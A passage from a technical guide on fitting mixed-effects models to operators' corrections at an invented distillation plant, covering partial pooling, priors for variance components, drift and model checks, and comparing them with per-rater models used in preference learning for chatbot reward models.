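The model now estimates *d* by comparing each operator with themselves in different conditions, while *g* captures the differences between operators who usually face different conditions. In the example, *m* is 0.8 for the senior operator and 0.2 for the junior. The model recovers *d* = 1.0 and estimates *g* = −1.67. Multiplying *g* by the 0.6 gap in *m* gives the full −1.0 °C difference between the two operators.

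As the statistical software maker Stata explains on its blog, testing whether *g* is zero is a way to check for this kind of correlation. With only twelve operators, the test is weak, so an inconclusive result is little reassurance. Having so few operators also leaves room for only one or two such averages in the model. *Double Machine Learning for Panel Data* (2026) describes a version that also adds averages by time period, which could account for an unusual week that affected everyone. It proves that on a balanced panel this version matches a model with separate effects for each unit and period.

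After this change, *v* is only part of the operator offset, and the analyst has to add *g* · *m* to get the whole. In the example, *v* is zero for both operators, although they differ by 1.0 °C in the same conditions, because *g* · *m* accounts for the difference. Some of that difference may be a response to conditions that the table omits, rather than personal style, if the senior operator's difficult periods are worse than *x* records.

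Adding averages also doesn't help when operators change the conditions. Bushnell and Wolfram worried that operators might cut a power plant's output when faulty equipment, such as a broken coal mill, made it less efficient, so that output partly reflected the fault. They therefore predicted output from statewide electricity demand, which such a fault would not affect. A chemical plant's analyst might use the planned feed rate in place of the actual one for the same reason.

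### Checks before fitting

The following checks need only the correction table, the rota and the maintenance records:

- Count the occasions for every combination of operator and crew, find the connected sets and calculate *N* + *J* − *G*. Then repeat the count using only occasions with a correction, because the equation for correction size uses only those rows. An operator who covered for another crew and changed nothing links the crews in the first count but not in the second.
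- Remove each covering operator in turn and see whether the crews stay connected. If everything depends on one person, any estimated difference between crews is partly a fact about that person.
- Tabulate crews against day and night, season, feed type and scheduled procedures, and look for empty or nearly empty cells.
- Make a 0/1 column for every operator and crew and ask a statistics package for the rank of the resulting matrix, which is the number of columns that carry separate information. For the invented plant it is 12 with the nested rota and 15 with the connected one. Adding a column for night shifts should raise the rank by one. If it doesn't, the model cannot separate night work from the people who do it.
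- Compare each operator's average conditions, and the full range as well. If senior operators see only difficult periods and juniors only easy ones, Mundlak's correction has nothing to work with, because nobody has worked in both.
- List the loops that every crew leaves in manual or corrects in the same direction, and have someone inspect the valves and sensors. Ask the crews about any loop that only one of them treats differently.

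If the crews are disconnected, the analyst can estimate a single combined effect for each operator or ask the plant to arrange some cover shifts between crews.

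## Fitting a mixed-effects model to corrections

The equation for correction size so far has terms for the process state, the crew and the operator. It also needs a term for the shift, because corrections that an operator makes on the same night tend to resemble each other. The full model is

correction = common mean + effects of process state + operator offset + crew effect + shift effect + residual

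or, in symbols,

correction = *c* + *d* · *x* + *v* + *r* + *h* + *e*

| Term | Meaning | Standard deviation at the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Common mean: the average operator's correction when *x* is zero | – |
| *d* · *x* | Change in the correction with feed, alarms and other recorded conditions | – |
| *v* | Operator offset | 0.8 °C |
| *r* | Crew effect, or routine | 0 for now |
| *h* | Shift effect: whatever moves all the corrections of one shift together, such as an impurity in the feed that nobody recorded | 0.6 °C |
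| *e* | Residual: scatter from one correction to the next | 1.2 °C |

These standard deviations, like the plant, are invented, and from here on they replace the figures used in earlier calculations. Their squares, the variance components, are 0.64, 0.36 and 1.44, totaling 2.44. Differences between operators therefore account for 26% of the variance in corrections under the same recorded conditions, shifts for 15%, and scatter for 59%.

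Only one operator sits at the invented plant's console during a shift, so separating *h* from *v* requires data from several shifts by the same operator. The operator's offset stays the same across those shifts, while the shift effect changes.

### Fixed effects, random effects and REML

The analyst can treat the twelve operator offsets as fixed or random effects. If they are fixed, the analyst estimates a separate coefficient for each operator from that operator's corrections alone. If they are random, the analyst assumes they come from one distribution, usually a normal centred on zero, and estimates its standard deviation from all twelve operators. A mixed-effects model contains both kinds of effect. Here *c* and *d* are fixed, and *v*, *r* and *h* are random.

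Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2012) explain in *Avoiding Boundary Estimates in Linear Mixed Models Through Weakly Informative Priors* that a fixed-effects model is mathematically a mixed-effects model with infinite variance between groups. A variance of zero gives every operator the common mean. Partial pooling lies between these extremes, at a point that depends on the estimated variance.

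Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014), in *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, describe a widely used package for the statistics language R. With lme4, the model takes one line:

`correction ~ x + (1 | operator) + (1 | crew) + (1 | shift)`

Each bracketed term specifies one random effect. The shift column needs a different label for every individual shift, such as "3 March, night". If the label is only "night", the software will estimate a single effect for all night shifts.

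The usual way to fit the model is restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the parameter values that make the recorded corrections most probable, but it tends to underestimate the variance between groups. It measures the operators' spread around a mean estimated from those same operators, which is always a little closer to them than the true mean is. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* fixes the same problem in a simple sample variance, and REML extends that fix to mixed models. With many corrections from every operator, ordinary maximum likelihood would underestimate the variance among twelve operators by about a twelfth and the variance among four crews by about a quarter.

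### How much to believe one operator's average

Suppose the common mean is +0.5 °C and operator 2 works one shift with *x* at zero. The operator enters corrections of +2.6, +1.4, +3.0 and +1.0 °C, which average +2.0 °C, or 1.5 °C above the common mean. Some of that difference may be operator 2's offset, and some may come from that night and from scatter.

Over *s* shifts of four corrections each, the variance of the error in an operator's average is

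*V* = 0.36/*s* + 1.44/(4*s*)

The first term divides by *s* and not 4*s* because all four corrections in a shift contain the same shift effect.

Before seeing any of operator 2's corrections, the best guess for the offset is zero, with a variance of 0.64. The corrections provide a second estimate, 1.5 °C, with a variance of *V*. The most accurate combination weights each estimate by the reciprocal of its variance, so the weight on the operator's own data is

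(1/*V*) / (1/*V* + 1/0.64) = 0.64 / (0.64 + *V*)

For one shift, *V* is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 and the weight is 0.64/1.36 = 0.47. The estimated offset is 0.47 × 1.5 = 0.71 °C, so operator 2's predicted next correction is about 0.5 + 0.71 = +1.21 °C. The table shows the same calculation for longer records with the same average of +2.0 °C.

| Shifts | *V* | Weight | Estimated offset (°C) | Standard error (°C) | Expected correction (°C) |
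|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.47 | +0.71 | 0.58 | +1.21 |
| 5 | 0.144 | 0.82 | +1.22 | 0.34 | +1.72 |
| 30 | 0.024 | 0.96 | +1.45 | 0.15 | +1.95 |

After one shift, an offset of zero is still quite plausible. After five it is not.

Extra corrections within a shift add much less information than extra shifts. Even if operator 2 made an unlimited number of corrections in one night, *V* would fall only to 0.36 and the weight would rise only to 0.64, the same as for two ordinary shifts. A model with no shift effect would treat the four corrections as independent and give them a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.47.

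Raj (2026) tested this kind of weighting in *PEBS* on 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The typical error in predicting held-out scores was 25.5 points with one calibration for everybody, 23.7 with a separate calibration for each person, and 23.3 with partial pooling. Most of the improvement came from calibrating each person separately. Pooling should help most for people with few ratings, or for operators with few shifts.

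### What the common mean represents

The common mean describes the average operator. Each operator's weight in the estimate is proportional to 1/(0.64 + *V*), so someone with thirty shifts has only about twice the weight of someone with one, which keeps the busiest operator from dominating the estimate.

In the earlier example of an operator who made 90 of a month's 200 corrections, the simple average was +1.6 °C, and weighting the operators equally gave +0.7 °C. With the variance components above and four corrections per shift, the model's estimate is about +0.8 °C.

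The value of *c* also depends on where *x* is zero. If *x* is the feed rate in t/h, *c* is the average correction for a column with no feed, which is not a useful quantity. Subtracting a typical feed of 40 t/h from *x* makes *c* the average correction at 40 t/h.

*c* includes any common bias or sensor error as well as the shared objective, so it should not be called the shared objective. A controller also needs the equation for the probability of a correction, which should have its own operator, crew and shift effects. How precisely the data determine *c* depends largely on the number of operators.

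### Why four crews need a prior

The example sets crew effects to zero partly because four crews provide little information about them. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random*, simulated plant heights on two to eight mountains. They found that with fewer than five mountains, estimates of the variance between mountains were biased towards zero, and many were exactly zero. Chung and colleagues give a simple case with ten groups, in which the true standard deviation between groups is half that of the noise. Maximum likelihood estimates the standard deviation between groups as zero 37% of the time.

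The invented plant would do worse. Suppose crew routines had a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, nobody changed crews and each operator worked thirty shifts. REML would estimate the crew variance as zero in about 43% of such datasets, compared with about 56% if the crews had no routines. An estimate of zero is therefore almost no evidence that crews are alike, although the software may still report standard errors as if the variance were known to be zero.

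A Bayesian version of the model handles this better. The analyst gives each unknown a prior, a probability distribution for its value before seeing the data, and the software combines the priors with the data to produce a posterior distribution. REML uses a single estimate of each standard deviation, whereas the Bayesian version averages over the plausible values. With only four crews, though, the prior strongly influences which values are plausible.

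In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) uses data on coaching for a school test to show how much the prior can matter when there are few groups. A uniform prior on the standard deviation between schools gave reasonable results with eight schools, but with only three of them it left a long tail of impossibly large values, which would have made the model pool the schools too little. A half-Cauchy prior, which is highest at zero and falls away slowly, removed most of that tail. Gelman set its scale at 25 points, a bit more than the standard deviation he expected. He recommends starting with a uniform prior unless there are fewer than about five groups.

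Gelman advises against the inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to a small number, which many analysts chose because it looked uninformative. In the eight-school data, it concentrated the estimates near zero. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) reports simulations in which half-*t* priors, which include the half-Cauchy, usually gave less biased standard deviations, but inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

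Accepting the software's default also means choosing a prior. Liu (2025), in *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models*, notes that the older program WinBUGS defaults to an inverse-gamma prior and the R package brms to a half-*t*. In Liu's simulations, priors that peaked at the true variance did better, but this was a best case because Liu knew the true variance.

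For the invented crews, a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 °C would be sensible. It puts 95% of its probability below about 1 °C, which suits a plant where nobody expects the crews to differ by several degrees. Gelman has also moved towards half-normal priors, and a 2018 post on his blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters*, favours them over the half-Cauchy. The analyst should then refit the model with scales of 0.25 and 1 °C.

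The refits matter because, under the nested rota, the crew standard deviation determines how the model splits a crew's average between routine and operator offsets. With the standard deviation of operator offsets now at 0.8 °C, the model attributes about 30% of crew A's 1.0 °C difference to routine when the crew standard deviation is 0.3 °C, and 63% when it is 0.6 °C. Data from four crews cannot rule out either value. If the split changes a lot between the three priors, the analyst should report only the sum of routine and offset.

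### Operators who react differently to feed

Two operators can make the same average correction but respond differently to feed rate. Suppose both correct by +0.5 °C at a feed of 40 t/h, but for each extra t/h, one adds 0.1 °C and the other subtracts 0.1 °C. At 46 t/h they enter +1.1 °C and −0.1 °C. If feed averages 40 t/h for both operators, their offsets will be identical.

An operator-specific slope lets the response to feed vary between operators. The model replaces *d* · *x* with (*d* + *k*) · *x*, where *k* is the difference between an operator's response to feed and the average response. In lme4, `(x | operator)` replaces `(1 | operator)`.

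Bates and colleagues illustrate such slopes with a sleep-deprivation study in which researchers measured 18 people's reaction times over ten days. Reaction time rose by an average of 10.5 milliseconds per day, and the individual slopes had a standard deviation of 5.9. Sleep loss therefore slowed some people by about 16 milliseconds a day and others by about 5, and the average slope alone would describe either group badly.

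Leaving out varying slopes can also create a false shared response. In the mountain simulations by Oberpriller and colleagues, the effect of temperature varied between mountains but averaged zero. A model that ignored the mountains still gave a significant average effect in about 20% of datasets when the mountains differed slightly and 80% when they differed more, instead of the intended 5%. Similarly, a controller could learn a plant-wide response to feed that is really the habit of two or three operators.

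Estimating an operator's slope requires varied conditions as well as many corrections. If *k* has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C per t/h across operators, and an operator makes 20 corrections while the feed varies with a standard deviation of 3 t/h, the error variance of that operator's slope is 1.44/(20 × 9) = 0.008, ignoring shift effects. The weight on the operator's own slope is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.008), or 0.56. If the feed varies by only 1 t/h, the weight drops to 0.12 and the estimate is mostly the group's slope.

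The model should normally allow an operator's offset and slope to be correlated. Bates and colleagues point out that fixing the correlation at zero makes the results depend on where *x* is zero, which would be an odd basis for a conclusion about operators. Suppose that at the invented plant the two are uncorrelated when feed is measured from 40 t/h, and that the standard deviation between operators is 0.8 °C at 40 t/h and 1.0 °C at 46 t/h. If the analyst measures feed from 46 t/h instead, the correlation becomes 0.6.

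### Extreme corrections, correlation over time and drift

The standard model assumes that residuals are normal and independent, and that offsets never change. Correction logs are likely to violate all three assumptions.

Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.2 °C, a residual of 8 °C is practically impossible, but operators do sometimes produce one in an emergency or by mistyping. If 19 of an operator's corrections average +2.0 °C and the twentieth is +10 °C, the average rises to +2.4 °C. Student's *t* distribution has heavier tails, so an occasional extreme entry doesn't move the estimate much. With four degrees of freedom and a scale of 1.2 °C, an entry 8 °C from the operator's usual value gets about a twelfth of the weight of one near it. The lme4 package assumes normal residuals, but brms can fit *t*-distributed ones. The analyst should still look up the extreme entries,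 because a correction made in an emergency may be the most useful one in the log.

The shift effect already accounts for correlation within a shift. Two corrections by the same operator in the same shift have a correlation of 0.36/1.80, or 0.2, beyond what the offset explains. But a bad batch of feed may last for several shifts and make their effects correlated too. If each pair of effects across five shifts has a correlation of 0.5, *V* doubles from 0.144 to 0.288, and the weight falls from 0.82 to 0.69. Five shifts spread over a year therefore give a more precise estimate of the operator's offset than five in one week. A plot of the estimated shift effects by date will usually show this correlation, and the model can then let it decline with the time between shifts.

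Offsets drift as operators learn. Suppose a new operator's offset starts at +2.0 °C and falls steadily to zero over thirty shifts. Because the record is long, a constant-offset model will give its average of +1.0 °C a weight of 0.96, even though the operator now accepts the recommendation.

One remedy is to let each offset take a small random step between shifts. If the steps have a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the best estimate eventually gives each new shift a weight of one ninth, and older shifts count progressively less. The standard error of this estimate levels off at about 0.28 °C no matter how long the record is, whereas under the constant-offset model it is 0.15 °C after thirty shifts and keeps falling. When all the operators drift together, a controller update or a drifting sensor is a more likely cause than a change in every operator, so the common mean needs a term for the month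 or the software version.

### The operator who is right and the two camps

Partial pooling improves estimates on average, but it can give a poor estimate for an operator who differs from the rest for a good reason. Suppose only operator 2 has noticed that the column runs too near its purity limit, and +2.0 °C is the right correction. After one shift, the model predicts a correction of only +1.21 °C from operator 2, because it treats much of the difference as noise.

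Thirty shifts solve that problem by letting the model estimate operator 2's corrections accurately. But the model still classes their difference from everyone else's as a personal offset, which is a worse problem because operator 2 was right. If the other eleven operators average +0.4 °C, operator 2 raises the common mean only to about +0.5 °C, so a controller that adopts the common mean will largely ignore operator 2's corrections. More data of the same kind will only make the estimate more precise, because the model has no information about whether a correction helped. Finding that out requires purity and steam data, or an experiment.

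A different problem arises when operators form two camps. Suppose six have offsets near −0.75 °C and six near +0.75 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.28 °C within each camp. The overall standard deviation is still 0.8 °C, so the variance components are the same as before. But no operator wants the common mean of +0.5 °C, because one camp wants about −0.25 °C and the other about +1.25 °C.

A normal distribution also shrinks these offsets towards the common mean, when they should shrink towards the mean of the operator's own camp. After five shifts, an operator whose average is 0.75 °C above the common mean gets an estimated offset of 0.61 °C. A model that allowed for two camps would give this operator a probability close to 1 of belonging to the upper one, and would estimate an offset of 0.74 °C.

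Vu, Hui and colleagues (2024) studied this situation with theory, simulations and wage data in *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction*. When the true distribution was a mixture, assuming a normal one almost always increased the average error in the predicted group effects, especially with few observations per group. The overall coverage of the prediction intervals changed little, so intervals can look well calibrated even when the assumed distribution has the wrong shape.

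On the other hand, McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, argue that worries about the normal assumption are often misplaced. They fitted four very different distributions to blood-pressure data from a trial of 2,763 women and obtained very similar regression coefficients. The two papers are mostly about different quantities. The estimated effect of feed, *d*, will probably change little if the assumed shape is wrong, but the error matters more for a controller that needs individual offsets or treats the common mean as a consensus.

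The two camps of operators may be hard to see in the estimates. With one shift per operator, errors of about 0.85 °C would blur a gap of 1.5 °C, and shrinkage would also narrow it. With thirty shifts each, the errors are about 0.15 °C, and a simple plot of the twelve offsets should show two clusters. The analyst should then look for a reason, such as the operators having had different trainers.

### Checking the fitted model

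The first check is to fit the model to simulated data with known answers, preferably before fitting it to the real log. *Simulate! Simulate!* (2018), a tutorial on mixed models, repeats this many times to show how sample size affects variance estimates. For a plant, the analyst should keep the real rota, conditions and number of corrections, and invent only the effects:

1. Draw twelve offsets with a standard deviation of 0.8 °C, a shift effect for every shift with 0.6 °C, and a residual for every correction with 1.2 °C.
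2. Add them to a chosen common mean and feed effect to make an artificial log.
3. Fit the model and compare its estimates with the chosen values.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times, and count how often the 95% intervals contain the truth and how often a variance comes out as zero.

Even with unlimited corrections from each of the twelve operators, the estimated operator standard deviation would fall between about 0.47 and 1.13 °C in 95% of the simulations. Across that range, the pooling weight rises from 0.24 to 0.64 for an operator with one shift, but only from 0.90 to 0.98 for an operator with thirty. Errors in the variance components therefore matter mainly for new operators and those who rarely work at the console. Simulating two camps of operators, or one operator whose offset drifts, is also useful for testing whether the other checks would detect them.

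In a posterior predictive check, the software draws a set of parameter values from the fitted model's posterior and uses them to generate an artificial log for the same occasions. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The analyst then compares each operator's real corrections with the artificial ones.

An operator's average correction is a poor basis for this comparison because the model has already used it to estimate the offset and will nearly always match it. Better choices are the spread of the operator's corrections, the share above +3 °C, the difference between corrections at high and low feed, and the change from the first half of the record to the second. If only 2 of the 1,000 artificial logs show as large a change between halves as operator 7's real log, operator 7's offset is probably drifting. With twelve operators and four measures, two or three results beyond the 5% level would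 be expected by chance.

To test whether the operators form camps, the software should draw twelve new offsets from the fitted normal distribution instead of reusing the estimated ones. The analyst can then check whether the largest gap between neighbouring operators' offsets in the real data is unusual compared with the simulated draws. With only twelve operators the test is weak, so passing it does not show that there are no camps.

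The last check is to refit the model with operators as fixed effects. The fixed-effects offset should be only slightly larger than the pooled one for an operator with thirty shifts, and about twice as large for an operator with one shift. A large difference for an operator with many shifts suggests an error in the data or the model. If *d* changes noticeably, the offsets probably depend on the conditions each operator faces, and the model should include the averages that Mundlak proposed.

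Oberpriller and colleagues recommend starting with correlated offsets and slopes, dropping the correlation if the software warns of a singular fit (a variance estimated as zero or a correlation as ±1), and switching to fixed effects if the warning persists. Their advice is for researchers who want only the average effect. An analyst who also needs the individual offsets would do better with a Bayesian fit and a reasonable prior, because fixed effects do not pool information across operators.

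The analyst can also compare the two versions by how well they predict corrections left out of the fit. The analyst should leave out whole shifts, because corrections from the same shift share a shift effect, and splitting a shift between the fit and the test would make the predictions look too good. This comparison covers only operators already in the data, and predicting a new operator's corrections is a harder test.

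## Using per-annotator models from preference learning

Developers who train chatbots on human judgements face much the same problem as an analyst with a correction log, because their raters, also called annotators, differ in how generous and careful they are. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same question. The developer fits a reward model to these comparisons so that it can score answers, then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

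Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the standard equation for a comparison:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = σ(*R*₁ − *R*₂)

Here *R* is an answer's score, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. If answer 1 scores one unit higher, 73% of comparisons should favour it. The equation has no term for the rater, so pooled training treats comparisons from a thousand people as if one person had made them all. Liu and colleagues warn that pooling can bias the scores when raters differ.

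Models that account for differences between raters go back to Dawid and Skene (1979). Their paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used patient records to estimate how often each observer made mistakes when nobody knew the patient's true condition. The model gives each observer a table of probabilities of reporting category *k* when the truth is *c*. Toloka's documentation for a software version, *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, describes how the algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers from the reports and current error rates, and re-estimating the error rates from those answers. A small group of raters can be enough. Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980), in *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, used a maximum-likelihood method to estimate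 the "true" fitness of 200 patients from the judgements of ten anaesthetists. Unlike a patient's condition, which is a fact, the best temperature for a column depends partly on the plant's objectives.

### An offset and a slope for each rater

If raters give numerical scores, the simplest model fits a line to each of them:

rating = *A* · *R* + *B* + scatter

The offset *B* is how generously the rater scores, and the slope *A* is how widely the rater spreads the scores. Comparisons cannot reveal *B*, because a rater who adds ten points to every answer still prefers the same answers. Corrections in °C can reveal an offset because they are numerical.

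Raj's PEBS method first trains one reward model on everybody's comparisons. It then fits a line to each person's ratings and shrinks the slope and offset towards the population average by partial pooling. The 1,394 people in the test mentioned earlier came from PRISM, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Compared with a single pooled line, separate unshrunk lines cut the error by 7.02% and shrunken lines by 8.58%.

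Most of this gain came from knowing how generous each rater was. Shrinking only the offsets gave a 7.46% improvement, or 87% of the full gain, and this improvement remained when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information about the answers. The slopes added only about one percentage point, and only with a working reward model. In PluriHarms, a set of 15,000 harm ratings by 100 people, however, adjusting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse than the pooled line, while adjusting both cut the error by 9.66%.

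Gains on PRISM were smaller in harder tests. The improvement was 7.55% when Raj fitted the lines to earlier ratings and predicted later ones, and 5.88% when he held out whole conversations, which is like holding out whole shifts from a correction log.

Despite the average improvement, PEBS made predictions worse for 28% of raters, and Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters where unusual views matter. PEBS did worse than the pooled line with about three ratings per person and better with five or more. Unshrunk lines needed about twenty ratings per person to match the pooled line. Grouping people by age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English could not replace the individual lines, which is a reason to doubt that seniority or job title could replace operator identity.

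PEBS failed badly with some base models, the pretrained language models from which developers build reward models. Raj tested it on HelpSteer2, a dataset that scores each answer on five attributes, including coherence. The dataset does not identify its raters, so he treated the five attributes as five raters. With reward models trained to predict coherence, PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% for Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. A 20% improvement for Mistral-Small was too uncertain to count.

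The two models that failed gave nearly the same coherence prediction to every answer. This would make a slope very hard to estimate, just as an analyst cannot estimate an operator's response to feed if the feed never changes. Raj treats the link between near-constant predictions and failure as an association, not a proven cause. The result is weak evidence about differences between people, since the test used attributes in place of raters, and PEBS gave gains with all three base models tried on the PRISM and PluriHarms ratings. It does show that calibration can amplify the faults of the underlying shared model.

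### Rankings and magnitudes

Raj proves that linearly recalibrating a rater's scores with a positive slope cannot change which option ranks first for that rater, because multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant preserves their order. On PRISM, the share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34% both with and without per-rater recalibration.

Suppose two operators at the invented plant rate three setpoints, 92, 93 and 94 °C, on a scale out of 100. The first gives 50, 56 and 52, and the second gives 30, 42 and 34. Both prefer 93 °C, and both sets of ratings fit the same underlying scores of 1.0, 1.6 and 1.2, with a slope of 10 for the first operator and 20 for the second. Now suppose the controller should leave 92 °C only for a gain of at least 10 points, because every move disturbs the column. Without recalibration, it would move to 93 °C based on the second operator's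 ratings, where the gain is 12, but stay at 92 °C based on the first operator's, where the gain is 6.

Some chatbot training also uses the size of score differences. PEBS improved the log-likelihood of held-out comparisons, which depends on that size, by an average of 5.7%. Most of the improvement came from a minority of raters with unusual baselines.

Offsets matter even more for corrections than for ratings. A rater's offset raises every score and doesn't change which option scores highest, but an operator's offset is part of the setpoint. Removing an offset of 1.0 °C from a correction of +2.0 °C changes the setpoint from 94.0 °C to 93.0 °C, which is a different action. The analyst should therefore test a model by its error in °C, because a model can predict the direction of every correction correctly and still be wrong by a degree.

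### A reliability for each rater

Another type of model leaves the scores alone and lets raters differ in how closely they follow them:

P(rater *j* prefers answer 1) = σ(*β*ⱼ · (*R*₁ − *R*₂))

If answer 1 scores one unit higher than answer 2, a rater with *β* = 1 prefers it 73% of the time, and a rater with *β* = 0.25 only 56% of the time. At *β* = 0 the rater chooses at random, and below zero the rater tends to choose the lower-scoring answer.

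Doubling every score and halving every *β* gives the same probabilities, so the data cannot determine the scale of either. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, fix the scale by centring the scores on zero and setting their root mean square to 1. Reversing the sign of every score and every *β* also leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is more dangerous because the model could learn the opposite of what people want.

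*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) settles the sign by starting every option with a score of zero. These scores favour neither direction, and all raters begin with equal trust, so the majority determines the direction. In simulations with three reliable raters and one who consistently chose the worse option, this method found the right direction in all 200 runs. When the scores started at large random values, training found the right direction in only 36% of runs, although the raters still began with equal trust. With one reliable rater and three contrary ones, starting from zero led to the wrong direction every time.

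If only one operator at the invented plant has noticed that the column runs too near its purity limit, and the other eleven prefer lower temperatures, the model could give this operator a negative *β*. It would then count each of the operator's votes for 94 °C as evidence for 92 °C, which is worse than ignoring them. A plant should not allow negative reliabilities unless it has independent reason to think an operator tends to prefer the worse setting.

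For corrections in °C, the natural equivalent of *β* is a separate residual standard deviation for each operator. Using one has little effect on the common mean once records are long. If the standard deviation is 0.6 °C for one operator and 2.4 °C for another, with the other variances as before, the steadier operator gets 2.2 times the weight in the common mean after one shift each. After thirty shifts the difference in weight is only 7%, because most of the uncertainty then comes from differences between operators rather than from the scatter in each operator's corrections.

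Consistency also doesn't show good judgement, since an operator who enters +2.0 °C every time, whatever the conditions, has no scatter. Liu and colleagues also point out that using a single *β* means assuming a rater is equally reliable in every context, but an operator might be steady in normal running and erratic during start-ups. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the constant with a function of known characteristics, which for operators might include years of experience. Twelve operators provide little data for estimating such a function.

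### Shared weights plus a personal deviation

People may also want different things. A third type of model scores each option on several attributes and gives each person a set of weights:

score for person *u* = *w*ᵤ · *s*, where *w*ᵤ = *G* + *b*ᵤ

The list *s* holds the option's attribute scores, *G* holds the weights everybody shares, and *b*ᵤ is one person's deviation from those weights. A penalty on large deviations pulls the estimated weights of people with little data towards *G*, as partial pooling does.

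Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, fitted this model to the choices 631 people made between pairs of AI-generated images, using 50 visual attributes. Personal weights predicted held-out choices 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points better than one shared set. Estimating *G* and the deviations together added 1.1 points for people with 21 to 30 training pairs and 0.7 for those with 31 to 60, but nothing for those with 11 to 20, who should benefit most from pooling. The comparison probably understates the value of pooling, because the version without joint estimation still pulled each person's weights towards a common set.

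For operators, the attributes might be purity, steam and throughput. Suppose that raising the column's setpoint by 1 °C gains one unit of purity but uses one more unit of steam, and that the shared weights are 1.0 for purity and 1.2 for steam. The change is worth 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the average operator leaves the setpoint alone. An operator whose weight on purity is 0.5 higher values the change at +0.3 and makes it. If a different feed doubles the extra steam needed, the same change is worth −0.9 to that operator, who now leaves the setpoint alone. A constant offset would wrongly predict another upward correction. The weights are therefore more useful than offsets, if the analyst can recover them from plant decisions.

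### Mixtures of subgroups

Mixture models assume that people fall into a few groups, each with its own scores:

P(answer 1 preferred) = Σₖ *π*ₖ · σ(*R*ₖ₁ − *R*ₖ₂)

Here *π*ₖ is the share of judgements from group *k*. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that when such groups exist, a single reward model has an error that neither more data nor a more flexible model can remove. If half the raters choose an answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, a single model's best prediction is 50%, which matches neither group.

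In Shen and colleagues' model, the shares depend on the question, not on who answered it. That suits anonymous data but would waste information in a correction log. Suppose one group of operators chooses the higher of two setpoints 80% of the time and an equally large group chooses it 20% of the time. A single choice of the higher setpoint gives odds of only 4 to 1 that the operator belongs to the first group. If the same operator chooses it eight times out of ten, the odds are 4⁶, or about 4,000 to 1. The analyst should assign each operator to a group, because assigning each row separately might split one operator's behaviour on two kinds of feed into two groups.

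Mixtures may still offer little to a small workforce. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on people's comparisons of their movements, varying the number of annotators while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. With 10 annotators, a mixture had almost no advantage over a single model. The advantage was much larger with 100. The mixture did worse than the single model on a door-opening task, where the researchers thought all annotators judged by the same event.

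### From raters to operators

| Model | Difference between raters | Difference between operators |
|---|---|---|
| Offset and slope | Generosity and use of the scale | Steady difference in °C, and size of response to the same conditions |
| Reliability | How closely choices follow the scores | Consistency from one correction to the next |
| Shared plus personal weights | Taste | Trade-offs between purity, steam and throughput |
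| Mixture | Groups with different tastes | Camps, such as operators with different trainers |

The slope suggests a useful economy for correction models. Instead of giving each operator a separate response to feed, alarms and weather, the analyst can multiply the whole shared response by one number:

correction = *c* + *A* · (*d* · *x*) + *v* + *e*

An operator with *A* = 1.5 responds 1.5 times as strongly as the average operator to everything. This could describe someone who habitually overshoots to speed up the column. Using *A* adds one number per operator instead of three, but it will mislead if the operator overreacts to alarms and ignores the weather.

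### Operators rarely face the same situation

Developers can show the same answer to many raters. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this overlap makes scores and reliabilities identifiable, apart from the choice of scale, sign and zero point. Their result requires every pair of raters to be linked by shared comparisons, directly or through other raters, much as covering operators link crews. At the invented plant, however, only one operator sits at the console at a time, so no two respond to the same recommendation at the same moment.

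The alternative is to assume that operators with the same recorded process state faced the same situation. Hosseini and colleagues' simulated raters judged entirely separate sets of options, and the method still worked because the raters shared one reward model. But in their simplest tests, the reward model had the same mathematical form as the true scores, and options were assigned to raters at random. A plant meets neither condition, because no one knows the right equation for a column's trade-offs and a rota gives senior operators the difficult periods. Hosseini and colleagues also say that sharing a reward model helps the fitting but does not make the parameters identifiable.

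PRISM resembles a plant in that people rated answers from their own conversations. A low offset could therefore mean that a rater was strict or that they received worse answers than the reward model's scores indicated. Both explanations predict the next rating equally well, but a controller needs to distinguish them because it should ignore an operator's habit and respond to a condition missing from the log.

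### Corrections change the plant

An operator's correction changes the column and often the controller's next recommendation, whereas scoring a chatbot's answer leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose an operator wants 94.0 °C and the controller recommends 92.0 °C, so the correction is +2.0 °C. The product becomes purer, and the controller lowers its recommendation to 91.5 °C to save steam. The operator still wants 94.0 °C but now has to enter +2.5 °C, so the offset appears to grow.

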